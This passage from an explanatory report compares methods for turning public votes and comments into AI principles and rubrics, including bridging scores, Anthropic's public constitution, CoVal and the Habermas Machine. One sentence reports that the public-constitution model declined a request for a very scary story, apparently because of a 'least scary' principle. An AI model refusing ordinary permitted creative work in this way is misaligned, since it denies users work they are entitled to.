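A scores 0 if zero is set at the four raters' position, and ties with B if zero is set at the six raters' position. In the third row, zero is set at the average rater, so A's score is its overall approval rate of 60%, an ordinary headcount. We can't tell from the ratings which row is right, because all four rows fit them equally well.

When the computer learns the raters' positions, the penalties determine where zero falls. The penalty on rater factors is smallest when zero is close to the larger camp, while the penalty on item intercepts is smallest when zero is placed to keep those intercepts small overall. A camp that supplies most of the raters, whether by chance or through coordinated rating, can therefore pull zero towards itself and raise the scores of the items it prefers. A developer can check for this by refitting the model with equal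 numbers of raters from each side.

The model also treats careful and careless raters alike. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once the model has accounted for ideology, every rater has equal influence on its estimate of a note's quality.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis's formula to choose principles for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and 275 remained after they removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries. The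 38,252 votes fill at most 14% of the feedback matrix.

Polis's method found two opinion groups. The statements' scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. To choose a cut-off, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic already used for its Claude models, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which gave a cut-off of 0.723. Merging similar statements left 75 principles. With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires at least 72.3% agreement in each group, or 85% if both agree equally. The researchers chose the cut-off to match the length of the existing constitution, so that training would work without changes, and not from a view about how much agreement is enough.

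*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This is partly right, because the formula protects the two clusters from each other but gives no special protection to a minority spread across both. For example, if 10% of each cluster object to a principle because of a disability and everyone else agrees with it, the principle scores 0.81 and passes.

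The researchers then trained two models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges responses against written principles and its judgments guide the training. The only difference was that one model used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
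| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo points are calculated from people's choices between two models' responses. The 22-point gap on harmlessness is only just statistically significant, and means that the model based on Anthropic's constitution would win about 53% of such comparisons. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, which the public principles mention and Anthropic's don't. Neither model leaned further left or right than the other in American political terms. The researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles.

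These results show that a publicly chosen constitution can produce a usable model. They provide little evidence about the bridging formula, because nobody trained a third model on principles chosen by simple majority. That model might not have differed much. On the median statement, the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was about 75 percentage points, so a simple majority would probably have chosen many of the same statements.

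The constitution also illustrates the complaint that bridging rewards blandness. It includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". The statements that AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, both failed because the groups didn't agree on them. A chatbot will get questions on which these conflict, and the public constitution gives no guidance on them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. Even bland principles can have odd effects. When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, apparently because one principle favours the "least scary" response.

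Part of the problem is the yes-or-no ballot. If we add a response that everybody rates at 6 to the ten-person example, it gets 100% approval and ties with B under all three formulas, even though all ten people prefer B. A developer can avoid this by using the bridging score only to make a shortlist, then asking people to rank the responses on it.

### Aligned and the Remesh dialogues

Aligned, which Energize AI developed with an OpenAI grant, uses the Community Notes model. Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligned* that tests with 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93% overall support. The code places raters on a single scale and accepts a guideline if it meets three conditions: an item intercept above 0.375, at least five ratings, and approval from at least 80% of its raters.

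The third test is a headcount, and it accounts for some of the 93%. It would exclude response A in the six-to-four case, whatever its bridging score. In the nine-to-one case A has 90% approval, so only the intercept could exclude it. Five ratings is a low minimum, because a guideline that half of all users support has a 19% chance of getting at least four approvals from five random raters. The developer therefore has to rely on the penalties to hold down scores based on so few ratings.

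*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team that met the small, strongly opposed group wrote three policies for AI assistants, each in about two weeks and for about $10,000. First, 250 to 300 Americans used Remesh to read about the issue, answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. Remesh's software estimated the missing votes. The team picked the answers with the highest minimum agreement across demographic groups, and GPT-4 turned them into policy clauses. Experts revised the draft, a second group of participants commented on it, and 1,000 new people voted on the result.

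| Policy | Overall support | Support in the least favourable group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% |

The groups were defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Support of 72% in the least favourable group is impressive for a subject as divisive as vaccines, and it comes from real votes on a finished text. But the people who opposed all restrictions were not one of the groups. If they were spread thinly across ages and parties, their objections would hardly have lowered support in any one group. The formula only takes account of these groups, so the team's solution doesn't necessarily help the people whose complaint illustrated the problem.

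Support for individual clauses in the medical policy again suggests that specific rules are harder to agree on. A clause telling the assistant to say that it isn't a doctor had 81% support, and general encouragement of healthy living had 80%. A clause ranking five kinds of medical source by trustworthiness had 64%. The policy included all three, so bridging didn't remove every specific rule. Konya and colleagues also acknowledge that the process doesn't directly handle questions that must be decided without consensus. For these, they suggest replacing the bridging score with a simple count of approvals.

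One clause, that the policy should change as new issues arise, had 85% support on average. This may be wise, since OpenAI reports that many of its grant teams found public opinion shifting, sometimes from one day to the next. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that the public should continually draft, test and revise a model's constitution.

### Asking the public about aims and experts about rules

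People who disagree about a rule may want the same outcome but expect the rule to have different effects. For example, two people may both want a chatbot to keep a user in crisis alive, but disagree about which response would do so. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tried to separate what people want from how they think it can be achieved by asking the public about objectives and leaving the rules to experts.

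The study covered three kinds of mental-health question, from general information to high-risk situations, and involved about 600 Americans and seven mental-health experts. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the public's statements with the highest minimum agreement across groups, the experts refined them, and a second sample of about 300 people voted on them. An objective was kept if more than 75% of people supported it overall and more than 66% did in every group. The final sets had 96 to 98% support overall and 92 to 96% in the least supportive group. An earlier mental-health policy, developed by a similar process, had 76% support overall.

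The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question. Each rule has a weight, which is the share of experts who thought it would help achieve an objective minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over the objectives. A language model judges how well a response follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the response's score is

score = Σ (weight × adherence) / Σ weight.

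If a response follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. On 65 test responses, these scores correlated closely with experts' direct judgments of whether a response served the objectives (r = 0.841). A response that the experts judged good scored higher than one they judged bad about 96% of the time.

This is a better answer to the blandness objection than asking the public for sharper principles, because the broad objectives lead to rules precise enough to apply. But it also moves much of the decision to seven experts. The rules' weights averaged 0.35, so the experts often thought a rule would make no difference to an objective, or disagreed about its effect. Some disputes are also about the aims themselves. The researchers looked for objectives that people share, and left accommodating those on which people differ to future work.

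### Why one study used two formulas

In 2024, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used bridging with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. After each side held separate dialogues, about 120 people joined a shared one. As with the OpenAI policies, software filled in the missing votes on participants' statements. The researchers then shortlisted statements in two ways.

The first shortlist contained statements whose minimum agreement across demographic groups passed a threshold. The researchers worried about relying on this threshold alone. With many groups, by age, gender, religiosity and so on, a statement that bridged the main conflict could fail because of one subgroup's low predicted agreement, and that prediction might be wrong. Chance alone can cause such failures. If 80% of every group supports a statement, and a developer samples 30 people from each of 20 separate groups, the lowest observed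 rate will average about 66%.

For the second shortlist they fitted the Community Notes model, plotted each statement by its factor and intercept, and kept those close to the point with factor 0 and intercept 2. This favours statements that have a high intercept and don't lean to one side, so a divisive statement ranks below a lukewarm one with the same intercept. In the fixed-camp example, A is 1.58 units from that point, and an item that half of each camp approves of is 1.50 away. A statement went forward if it was on either shortlist, which reduced the risk of losing a good candidate early.

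A language model condensed the shortlisted statements, and people from each side reviewed the wording. Participants then voted on the condensed statements, and the researchers used no predicted votes. For this vote they specified three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. A two-way division might have marginalised the third group. Each group had equal influence whatever its size. All ten published statements had at least 84% agreement in every group.

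Konya and colleagues warn that methods based only on agreement may favour "anodyne" statements, and they suggest combining bridging scores with a measure of how concrete a statement is. Their own results are more encouraging. A call for an end to occupation and settlement expansion, which is not an anodyne demand, still passed, though with the lowest figure, 84%. However, the participants were all peacebuilders, and the wider populations would probably agree on less.

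### Groups, dimensions, thresholds and missing votes

Declared groups suit a developer who knows which divisions matter and can defend the list. They let outsiders check the result for each group, but they require personal data. Huang and colleagues chose not to use such data in their analysis, partly for privacy. Learned groups require only the votes and can reveal a division that nobody thought to declare, but they depend on which statements people voted on. If most of the statements concern politeness, the computer may divide people into formal and informal camps and miss a religious minority that objects to two statements out of 200. A developer can learn the groups from the votes and still declare a few that need protection.

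The number of dimensions raises the same issue for the Community Notes model. Suppose that politics explains most disagreements, and that 80% of people on both the left and the right are under 50. All the younger people approve of an item and all the older people reject it. Approval is then 80% on each side, so a model with only a political dimension gives the item an intercept of 0.8, as if it had bridged the divide. With a second dimension for age, and younger and older people fixed at +1 and −1, the intercept is 0.5. But each extra dimension requires more data. With three dimensions, the model has to estimate four numbers for every item, and five ratings are not enough to do that reliably.

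Thresholds don't transfer between formulas, or even between two fits of the same formula. Adding the penalties lowered B's intercept from 1 to 0.87 without any change in the votes, so a fixed cut-off becomes stricter as the penalties grow. If all groups approve at the same rate, a product of 0.723 requires 85% approval from each of two groups, but 90% from each of three. A minimum agreement rate is easier to explain, because "at least two thirds of every group" means the same thing for any number of groups. It is best for the developer to set the threshold before seeing which items pass, whichever formula they use.

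Energize AI's code leaves missing votes out of the calculation, which works if the people who rated an item resemble those who didn't. Remesh predicts missing votes, which gives every group a figure for every statement. Predictions are a particular risk for bridging, since software that learns from past disagreements may predict the usual split on a statement that would have united people. It may also predict agreement that doesn't exist. Both Remesh projects used predicted votes to find candidate statements and real votes to approve them. The final vote can catch false agreement, but it can't recover a good statement that the predictions excluded, so a few statements with low predicted scores are worth adding to the final ballot.

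## Turning written comments and criteria into one score

Ratings, rankings and votes don't show why people prefer a response. In the ten-person example, suppose the six people who love response A like it because it answers directly, and the four who reject it do so because it leaves out a safety warning. A developer who knew this could write a direct response that includes the warning, and perhaps satisfy all ten. They couldn't find that response by counting votes on A, B and C. Reasons also help to separate mistakes from differences in values, because anyone can check whether a total is wrong, but not whether an answer is too blunt.

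Turning thousands of sentences into numbers is difficult. Language models have done much of this work in recent projects, which adds a new source of error. People also vary in how well they can explain what they want.

### How CoVal turns comments into criteria

OpenAI built its CoVal dataset, released in January 2026, to record the reasons behind people's preferences. The name is short for "crowd-originated, values-aware rubrics". A rubric is a list of written criteria for a good response, and each criterion is a rubric item. Hitzig and colleagues built the dataset in four steps:

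1. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of prompts on subjects where values matter.
2. For each prompt, they rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative one meant "avoid this", and the size showed how much the person cared. They could also write and rate criteria of their own, which no other participant saw.
3. Language models removed items that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, along with remarks such as "I like this". This left about 15,000 items for 986 prompts, or roughly 15 per prompt. They make up the full version, CoVal-full.
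4. Language models, with human review, condensed each prompt's items into a shorter version, CoVal-core. They rewrote every item as something to aim for, merged duplicates, and kept up to four items that had high average ratings and did not conflict.

One prompt is about whether universal basic income would help the American economy. The full version has four differently worded items requesting evidence from places that have tried it, while the core has only one item on evidence. The other three core items are to give arguments for and against, to discuss the effect on people's incentive to work, and to avoid implying that poorer people are lazy. The core leaves out a request for a short history of the idea.

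### What the fourth root decides

In the full version, a response earns points for each item it satisfies:

item's contribution = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions and divide by the highest possible score. For the core, they use the share of items the response satisfies.

If 16 people give an item an average rating of +6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If only its author has rated an item, at +9, it contributes 9. The table compares this rule with two alternatives. The last column uses a hypothetical rubric of about CoVal's average length, with six items that 16 people rated +6 and nine that only their authors rated, at +9.

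| Rule | Exponent | Item rated +6 by 16 people | Item rated +9 by its author | Authors' nine items, share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0 | 6 | 9 | 69% |
| CoVal | 1/4 | 12 | 9 | 53% |
| Plain sum | 1 | 96 | 9 | 12% |

The exponent determines how much support from other people counts. With a plain mean, one enthusiast outweighs 16 people who agree with one another. With a plain sum, the criteria that people wrote themselves hardly matter. Under CoVal's rule, an item rated +6 needs at least six raters to outweigh an item that one person rated +9. Hitzig and colleagues wanted each additional rater to add less weight than the one before, and they acknowledge that other scoring rules might work better.

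The survey's design also favours written-in items. If eight people rate a ready-made item +9 and eight rate it −9, the mean is zero and the item has no effect. But an equally divisive demand that one person writes in keeps all 9 points, because nobody else rates it. People also tend to write in only what they care about. A developer could correct for this by showing some of the written items to other participants, although the survey would take longer.

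### How well the scores predict people's rankings

For the validation study, 982 people, 685 from the original survey and 297 new, ranked responses to 140 of the prompts. Each prompt had three responses: the crowd's original favourite and two rewrites of it by a language model. One rewrite followed some of the criteria, while the other aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

When two responses had different CoVal scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues also averaged the raters' rankings into one crowd ranking for each prompt. The full version's scores matched the crowd's order for 75% of pairs, and the core's scores matched it for 76%.

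These figures differ because individuals often disagree with the crowd. Suppose, for simplicity, that 72% of people side with the crowd on every pair. Even a score that always matched the crowd would predict an individual's choice only 72% of the time. A score that matches the crowd on 75% of pairs would be right about individuals

0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 61%

of the time. On the same assumption, two randomly chosen people would agree with each other only 60% of the time, so the score would predict a person's choice about as well as another person's choice does. The 60% figure is therefore better than it looks. The 75% figure, meanwhile, tells us nothing about how well the score serves people who disagree with the crowd.

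The rewriting may also have made the task easier. On the original survey's responses, the full version matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the core on 58%, where guessing would give 50%. This was despite larger gaps between those responses' CoVal scores, which generally make preferences easier to predict. Perhaps people like polished answers, which also happen to meet more criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of results are hard to compare because the responses were so different.

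The stronger argument for CoVal is that people can inspect and dispute its scores criterion by criterion, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model's score. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One version of GPT-5 met all four core criteria. Another met two, because it didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love or supply a short script. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't give parents the advice about love can delete that criterion and recalculate. The scores become three out of three and two out of three, so the first version still scores higher.

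### From justifications to proposed rules

People in the same survey also wrote explanations of their rankings, in their native language if they preferred. In its August 2025 study, OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings and explanations into changes to its Model Spec.

In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where people's rankings differed from those of a model applying the Model Spec. It proposed new wording, and the ranking model ranked again using it. The system selected changes that brought the model's rankings closer to people's. One variant read large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, while another read one conversation at a time to catch subtler problems. The two variants' proposals overlapped substantially.

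In the other method, a researcher read the feedback as a whole and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked each one against participants' explanations. In one conversation, the researcher realised that people would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read comments from a million people.

The automated method has a clear objective, agreement with the crowd's rankings, but its results depend on the ranking model. Another model might interpret the same rule differently and so favour different changes. Participants might also reject a change that improves agreement on the survey's prompts if they read it, but OpenAI did not show them the final proposals. They had also compared the responses without weighing principles against each other, such as access to erotica against children's safety.

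### The Habermas Machine

Written opinions can also produce a shared text instead of a score. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, present a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works as follows:

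1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's written opinion. The Schulze rule, described earlier, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The system repeats this process to produce several finalists. The people rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule again picks the winner.
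5. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

Bakker and colleagues' earlier system chose drafts with a welfare function. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains that rankings avoid comparing how strongly different people feel and give people less incentive to exaggerate. The essay also reports that the simulated election contributed more to groups' endorsement of the statements than any other part of the system did.

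Tessler and colleagues tested the system with more than 5,700 people in Britain. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and received some training, plus a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. This lead is modest, and the human mediators weren't professionals, but the machine took only seconds to write a statement. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

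People preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68% of the time. To check that people weren't just rewarding their own extra effort, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements ignored the critiques. Groups ranked those statements below the ones that used the critiques.

The process also changed people's opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so an 80–20 split counts as 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and the share of unanimous groups in one set rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change among people who only read one another's opinions.

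To see how the statements treated minorities, the researchers compared each statement's position with those of the opinions it was based on. Where groups disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26%.

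### Objections to the Habermas Machine

An average weight of 0.36 doesn't protect the minority in any particular group. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze rule lets even a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters consider interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If 51% of voters slightly prefer the insult, the rule elects the insult because it ignores how many neutral statements there are.

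Chooi and colleagues would require the winner to be in the proportional veto core, the set of statements that no coalition of voters can block. The idea comes from the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition with a share t of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 1 − t of the possible statements to it. In the example, 2% of voters can block the insult because they prefer 99% of the statements to it and need more than 98%.

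In the ten-person example, the four people who dislike A can block it if they prefer more than 60% of the responses to it. They prefer B and C, which are two thirds of the responses, so they can block A. The six who prefer A to B would need to prefer more than 40% of the responses to B to block it, but they prefer only A, which is one third. All ten can block C, so B wins. If the split is nine to one, the one person who dislikes A can't block it, but the other nine can block B, so A wins. The result depends on the size of the minority, as it did when we added up utilities, but this method needs only rankings.

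The size of each coalition's veto depends on how often the language model produces each kind of statement, so whoever chooses the model influences what a minority can block. Chooi and colleagues tested the idea with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements per trial. The Schulze rule sometimes chose statements far from the core. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground did well, but they did much worse when the model was poorly adapted to the population. Simulated voters can't show how often the problem arises among real people.

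Other critics question the goal. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that high approval can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the machine produced wording that nobody objected to. The comparison with people who only read one another's opinions suggests that the statements influenced views, but not that they did so by giving good reasons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. Such a statement may be enough for a discussion group, but a chatbot has to act on a rule, so wording that each side interprets differently only postpones the dispute.

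*Habermolt* (2026) describes a later system that gives each participant an AI agent. The agents rank the candidate statements and can add one if an important position is missing. The system then uses the Schulze rule to pick the winner. Participants can correct the opinion their agent works from. This design makes the list of candidates less dependent on a single model, but each agent can still misread its participant.

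### How language models distort what people wrote

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes inclusion bias, which leaves some people's views out, from hallucination bias, which misstates them. A participant can spot a misstatement by reading the summary, but other people will find it harder to notice an omission without checking the original comments.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of 18 language models that summarised Americans' opinions on public questions. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, the researchers asked 1,000 people whether they thought their view differed from most people's. The summaries represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the tariff question and about 0.02 for the AI question. Summary quality stopped improving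 once the models had about 100 opinions.

The size of these gaps is uncertain because another AI model did the scoring. The researchers had trained it on people's ratings of summaries, but its scores correlated only about 0.48 with human judgments. Language models without this training did worse. Still, the gap was in the same direction for all 18 models. The Habermas Machine's revised statements, by contrast, gave minorities extra weight, perhaps because people could object to the first version.

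Condensing criteria into CoVal's core can lose an important disagreement without misquoting anyone. In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. On average, raters wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, but they also wanted a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Neither item appears in the core, which covers legal risks, stereotypes, the business case for women leaders and job advertisements. A chatbot that condemned the manager's plan and one that avoided any moral comment could therefore both get full marks.

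Some conflicts may remain in the core as well. For the parent's question about being gay, one core item is that the chatbot should keep a neutral tone and not give personal opinions, and another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are morally equal to heterosexual ones. The condensing process treated these as compatible, but many readers would see a conflict.

### Decisions between the comments and the score

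Cleaning the comments can exclude people who write less clearly, including those writing in a second language. A developer can check for this by having people review a sample of the discarded comments and by comparing how often the filter discards comments from different countries or language groups.

Merging similar items changes how much they count. Suppose ten people each write a version of the same warning and rate it +9. Under CoVal's rule, the warnings contribute 90 points as separate items, but only 9 × 10^(1/4), or about 16, if a language model merges them into one item with ten raters. With a plain mean, merging would cut the total from 90 to 9, while a plain sum would keep it at 90. Unless the developer uses a plain sum, whether the model treats two sentences as equivalent can therefore affect the score more than any one person's rating.

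Resolving conflicts by average rating favours the larger group. Suppose the six people in the ten-person example rate four criteria +10, and the other four people rate them −2. The smaller group rates four other criteria +10, and the larger group rates those −2. The averages are 5.2 and 2.8, so the larger group's criteria fill all four places in the core. A developer could reserve places for each group, or ask participants directly which of two conflicting criteria should take priority. Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting separate results for subgroups when people are divided.

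Equal weights are simple but can produce odd results. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the core counts the use of simple analogies as much as the accuracy of the facts, so a response with invented facts could still score three out of four. A chatbot trained on long rubrics may also learn to write long answers that cover every item superficially.

The developer also has to decide how far to trust a model to write criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) found that AI judges were less accurate with criteria they had written than with human-written ones, and that extra computation didn't close the gap. Learning criteria from people's comments may help. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) found that repeatedly refining criteria drawn from experts' comments brought the criteria closer to a reference list in four of six fields, but also added inappropriate ones in some fields.

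Tessler and colleagues found that a small reward model they had trained on people's rankings of statements outperformed the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro with only a written prompt, so a newer or larger model does not necessarily interpret comments better. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a developer should repeat the comparison with current ones. If two models produce different scores from the same comments, the commenters can best judge which model understood them. The developer can show them the merged criteria or draft rules and ask whether their point is still there.

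## Whether optimised measures do better than vote counts when tested

An optimised measure takes more work to build than a vote count, and whether it gives better results depends on what a test counts as better. A method that predicts other people's ratings well may be no better than a vote count at finding correct answers or choosing something that opposing groups will accept. The largest real-world test comes from Community Notes, which changed its rule on 28 February 2022.

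Until then the system, which began as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X), published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". This is much stricter than a simple majority, though it is usually described as majority rule. In the ten-person example, an 84% rule would reject response A with six approvals and accept it with nine. Comparisons with the old rule therefore show how bridging compares with a supermajority, but reveal little about how it compares with a simple majority.

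### What readers believed after seeing a note

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey experiment in which Twitter tested possible replacements in December 2021. Some respondents saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with a note. Both groups said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group rated how helpful the note was. By this standard, a good rule picks notes that reduce agreement with misleading claims and that both Democrats and Republicans find helpful.

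| Result in December 2021 | Notes passing the 84% rule | Notes chosen by the bridging formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in agreement with the tweet's claim | 22% | 41% |
| Democrats who found the notes helpful | 71% (± 3) | 75% (± 6) |
| Republicans who found the notes helpful | 35% (± 6) | 47% (± 12) |

The bridging formula looks much better, especially on the first measure, but it was also far more selective. Notes that passed the 84% rule account for 89% of the responses behind the first row, and notes the formula chose account for 24%. Some notes are in both sets. A stricter vote threshold, such as 95%, might also have picked out better notes, but Twitter didn't test one.

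The two sets of notes also belonged to different tweets. The study's unweighted regressions imply that, among people who saw no note, 32% agreed with the tweets whose notes the formula chose, compared with 23% for the 84% rule. Among people who saw the notes, the figures were about 21% and 20%. The formula's effect was larger because more people agreed with its tweets when they saw no note, while agreement among those who saw the notes was almost the same. Picking notes for the most convincing tweets may be useful, but it is different from picking better-written or more persuasive notes.

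Twitter also used the December survey to choose the formula from several candidates. A formula chosen this way tends to look better than it is, because its score is partly due to luck. In an April 2022 survey with 46 new notes, the reduction was 26%, much closer to the 84% rule's earlier result. However, that survey didn't include the old rule for comparison, and some of its notes scored slightly too low for publication.

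The measured effect also depended on which question people were asked. In April, notes reduced agreement with the tweets' claims but had no detectable effect on whether people called the tweets accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept a correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

### Community Notes before and after the switch

A rule may also change how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Its data cover 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, counting people active in both periods twice.

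The researchers linked each rater to the authors whose notes that person tended to like or dislike. A computer then divided the contributors into two camps so that as few links as possible were out of place, meaning dislikes within a camp or likes between camps. The researchers compared the result with what they got after shuffling the likes and dislikes at random:

alignment = 1 − (misplaced links / misplaced links after shuffling).

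Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, so misplaced links rose from 26% to 35% of the number expected by chance. The share of negative links also rose, from 32% to 39%. Contributors had become more critical of one another but less clearly divided into two opposing camps. The pattern was stronger when the researchers limited the second period to people who had also taken part in the first, so new arrivals don't explain it.

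Bridging could plausibly have this effect, because raters have less to gain from voting with their camp when support from one side can no longer get a note published, and a banner told contributors about the new rule. However, the study had no comparison group that kept the old rule, so it can't establish the cause. The number of people submitting ratings also roughly doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813 before filtering. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, so the notes probably covered different subjects afterwards, and the researchers did not separate them by topic. Bertani and colleagues suggest that negative ratings may have risen because contributors were trying to earn the right to write notes. Contributors could earn it by giving ratings that matched the eventual outcome, and pointing out a flaw takes less effort than checking a note's sources.

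The evidence on quality is weaker. The researchers drew 80 notes at random from each period and had ten outside evaluators judge each one. A note's score is the percentage who found it helpful minus the percentage who did not. The mean score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, so the average share of evaluators who found a note helpful rose from about 58% to 64%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), but a study with so few notes would detect a true difference of this size only about a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 270 notes from each period.

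The sample included notes whether or not the system had published them, so the evaluation tested whether people were writing better notes. Even a significant result would not have shown that the new rule chose better ones. To compare the rules, the evaluators would have had to judge the notes that each rule approved.

The new rule also produced verdicts on a smaller share of notes, although that share grew over time. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, cite research suggesting that only about 10% of notes get published, and a report that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never reached enough agreement. The old rule might have blocked many of those notes too, since 84% is a high threshold on a divisive subject. Still, testing only published notes will miss the accurate ones that go unpublished.

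### Why finer ratings give a formula more to work with

If the goal is to learn what a population thinks, a better method is one that needs fewer raters. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives of other generations at holiday gatherings. Everybody answered every question on an eleven-point scale from −5 to 5. The researchers then tried to predict the spread of 19 people's answers from a sample of the other 20.

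The simple method they tested was regularised averaging, which blends the sample's answers with the usual pattern of answers across all questions:

prediction = γ × usual distribution + (1 − γ) × distribution in the sample.

The weight γ keeps the prediction from depending too much on a few people. The more sophisticated method was a small neural network that learned from other questions how the sample's answers related to those of the 19. To see how the scale affected the results, the researchers also converted the eleven-point answers to five-point and two-point scales.

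| Scale | Raters used by the average | Raters the network needed to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Two-point | 18 | about 17 |
| Five-point | 18 | about 10 (44% fewer) |
| Eleven-point | 18 | about 8 (54% fewer) |

The ten-person example shows why the network gained so little from binary answers. Suppose a developer wants to estimate what share of a population would rate response B at 8 or more. Four of the ten people did, so the plain average is 40%. It would still be 40% if the other six had rated B at 0 instead of 7, because the average depends only on whether each rating reaches 8. But when someone gives a 7, others with similar tastes may well give an 8, and a network can learn this from the full ratings. If people were asked only whether they would rate B at 8 or more, that information was never collected, and the network can add little to the count.

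The network knew who gave each binary answer, so it could still have learned whose answers were most informative. In this dataset, that reduced the number of raters needed by only about one in 18. Weighting raters individually, as the accuracy-weighting methods described earlier do, may help more when some raters are experts and others are careless.

Kagrecha and colleagues note that several prominent AI projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response, then keep only which response they preferred. The researchers repeated their test with error measures similar to those used to train reward models. The network then needed 29% fewer raters on the five-point scale and 36% fewer on the eleven-point scale. Knowing how strongly people held a preference therefore helped even when the aim was only to estimate the share of people on each side.

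Training the network offsets part of this reduction, because it requires answers from a second group of people. In the researchers' example, a developer collecting 20 ratings on each of 10,000 items needs 200,000 ratings for the simple method. With the network, the developer needs 14 ratings per item plus 20 extra ratings on each of 1,000 training items, for a total of 160,000, or 20% fewer.

It isn't clear that the saving would hold in a typical AI dataset. The network's data included answers from the same people on every question, while a feedback matrix for AI responses is mostly empty. The binary results may also differ from those of a real yes-or-no survey, since the researchers assigned neutral answers to one side at random. Neither method makes a collective decision, because even a perfect forecast that 60% of people prefer A to B doesn't settle whether A should win.

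### Overturning a majority of AI answers

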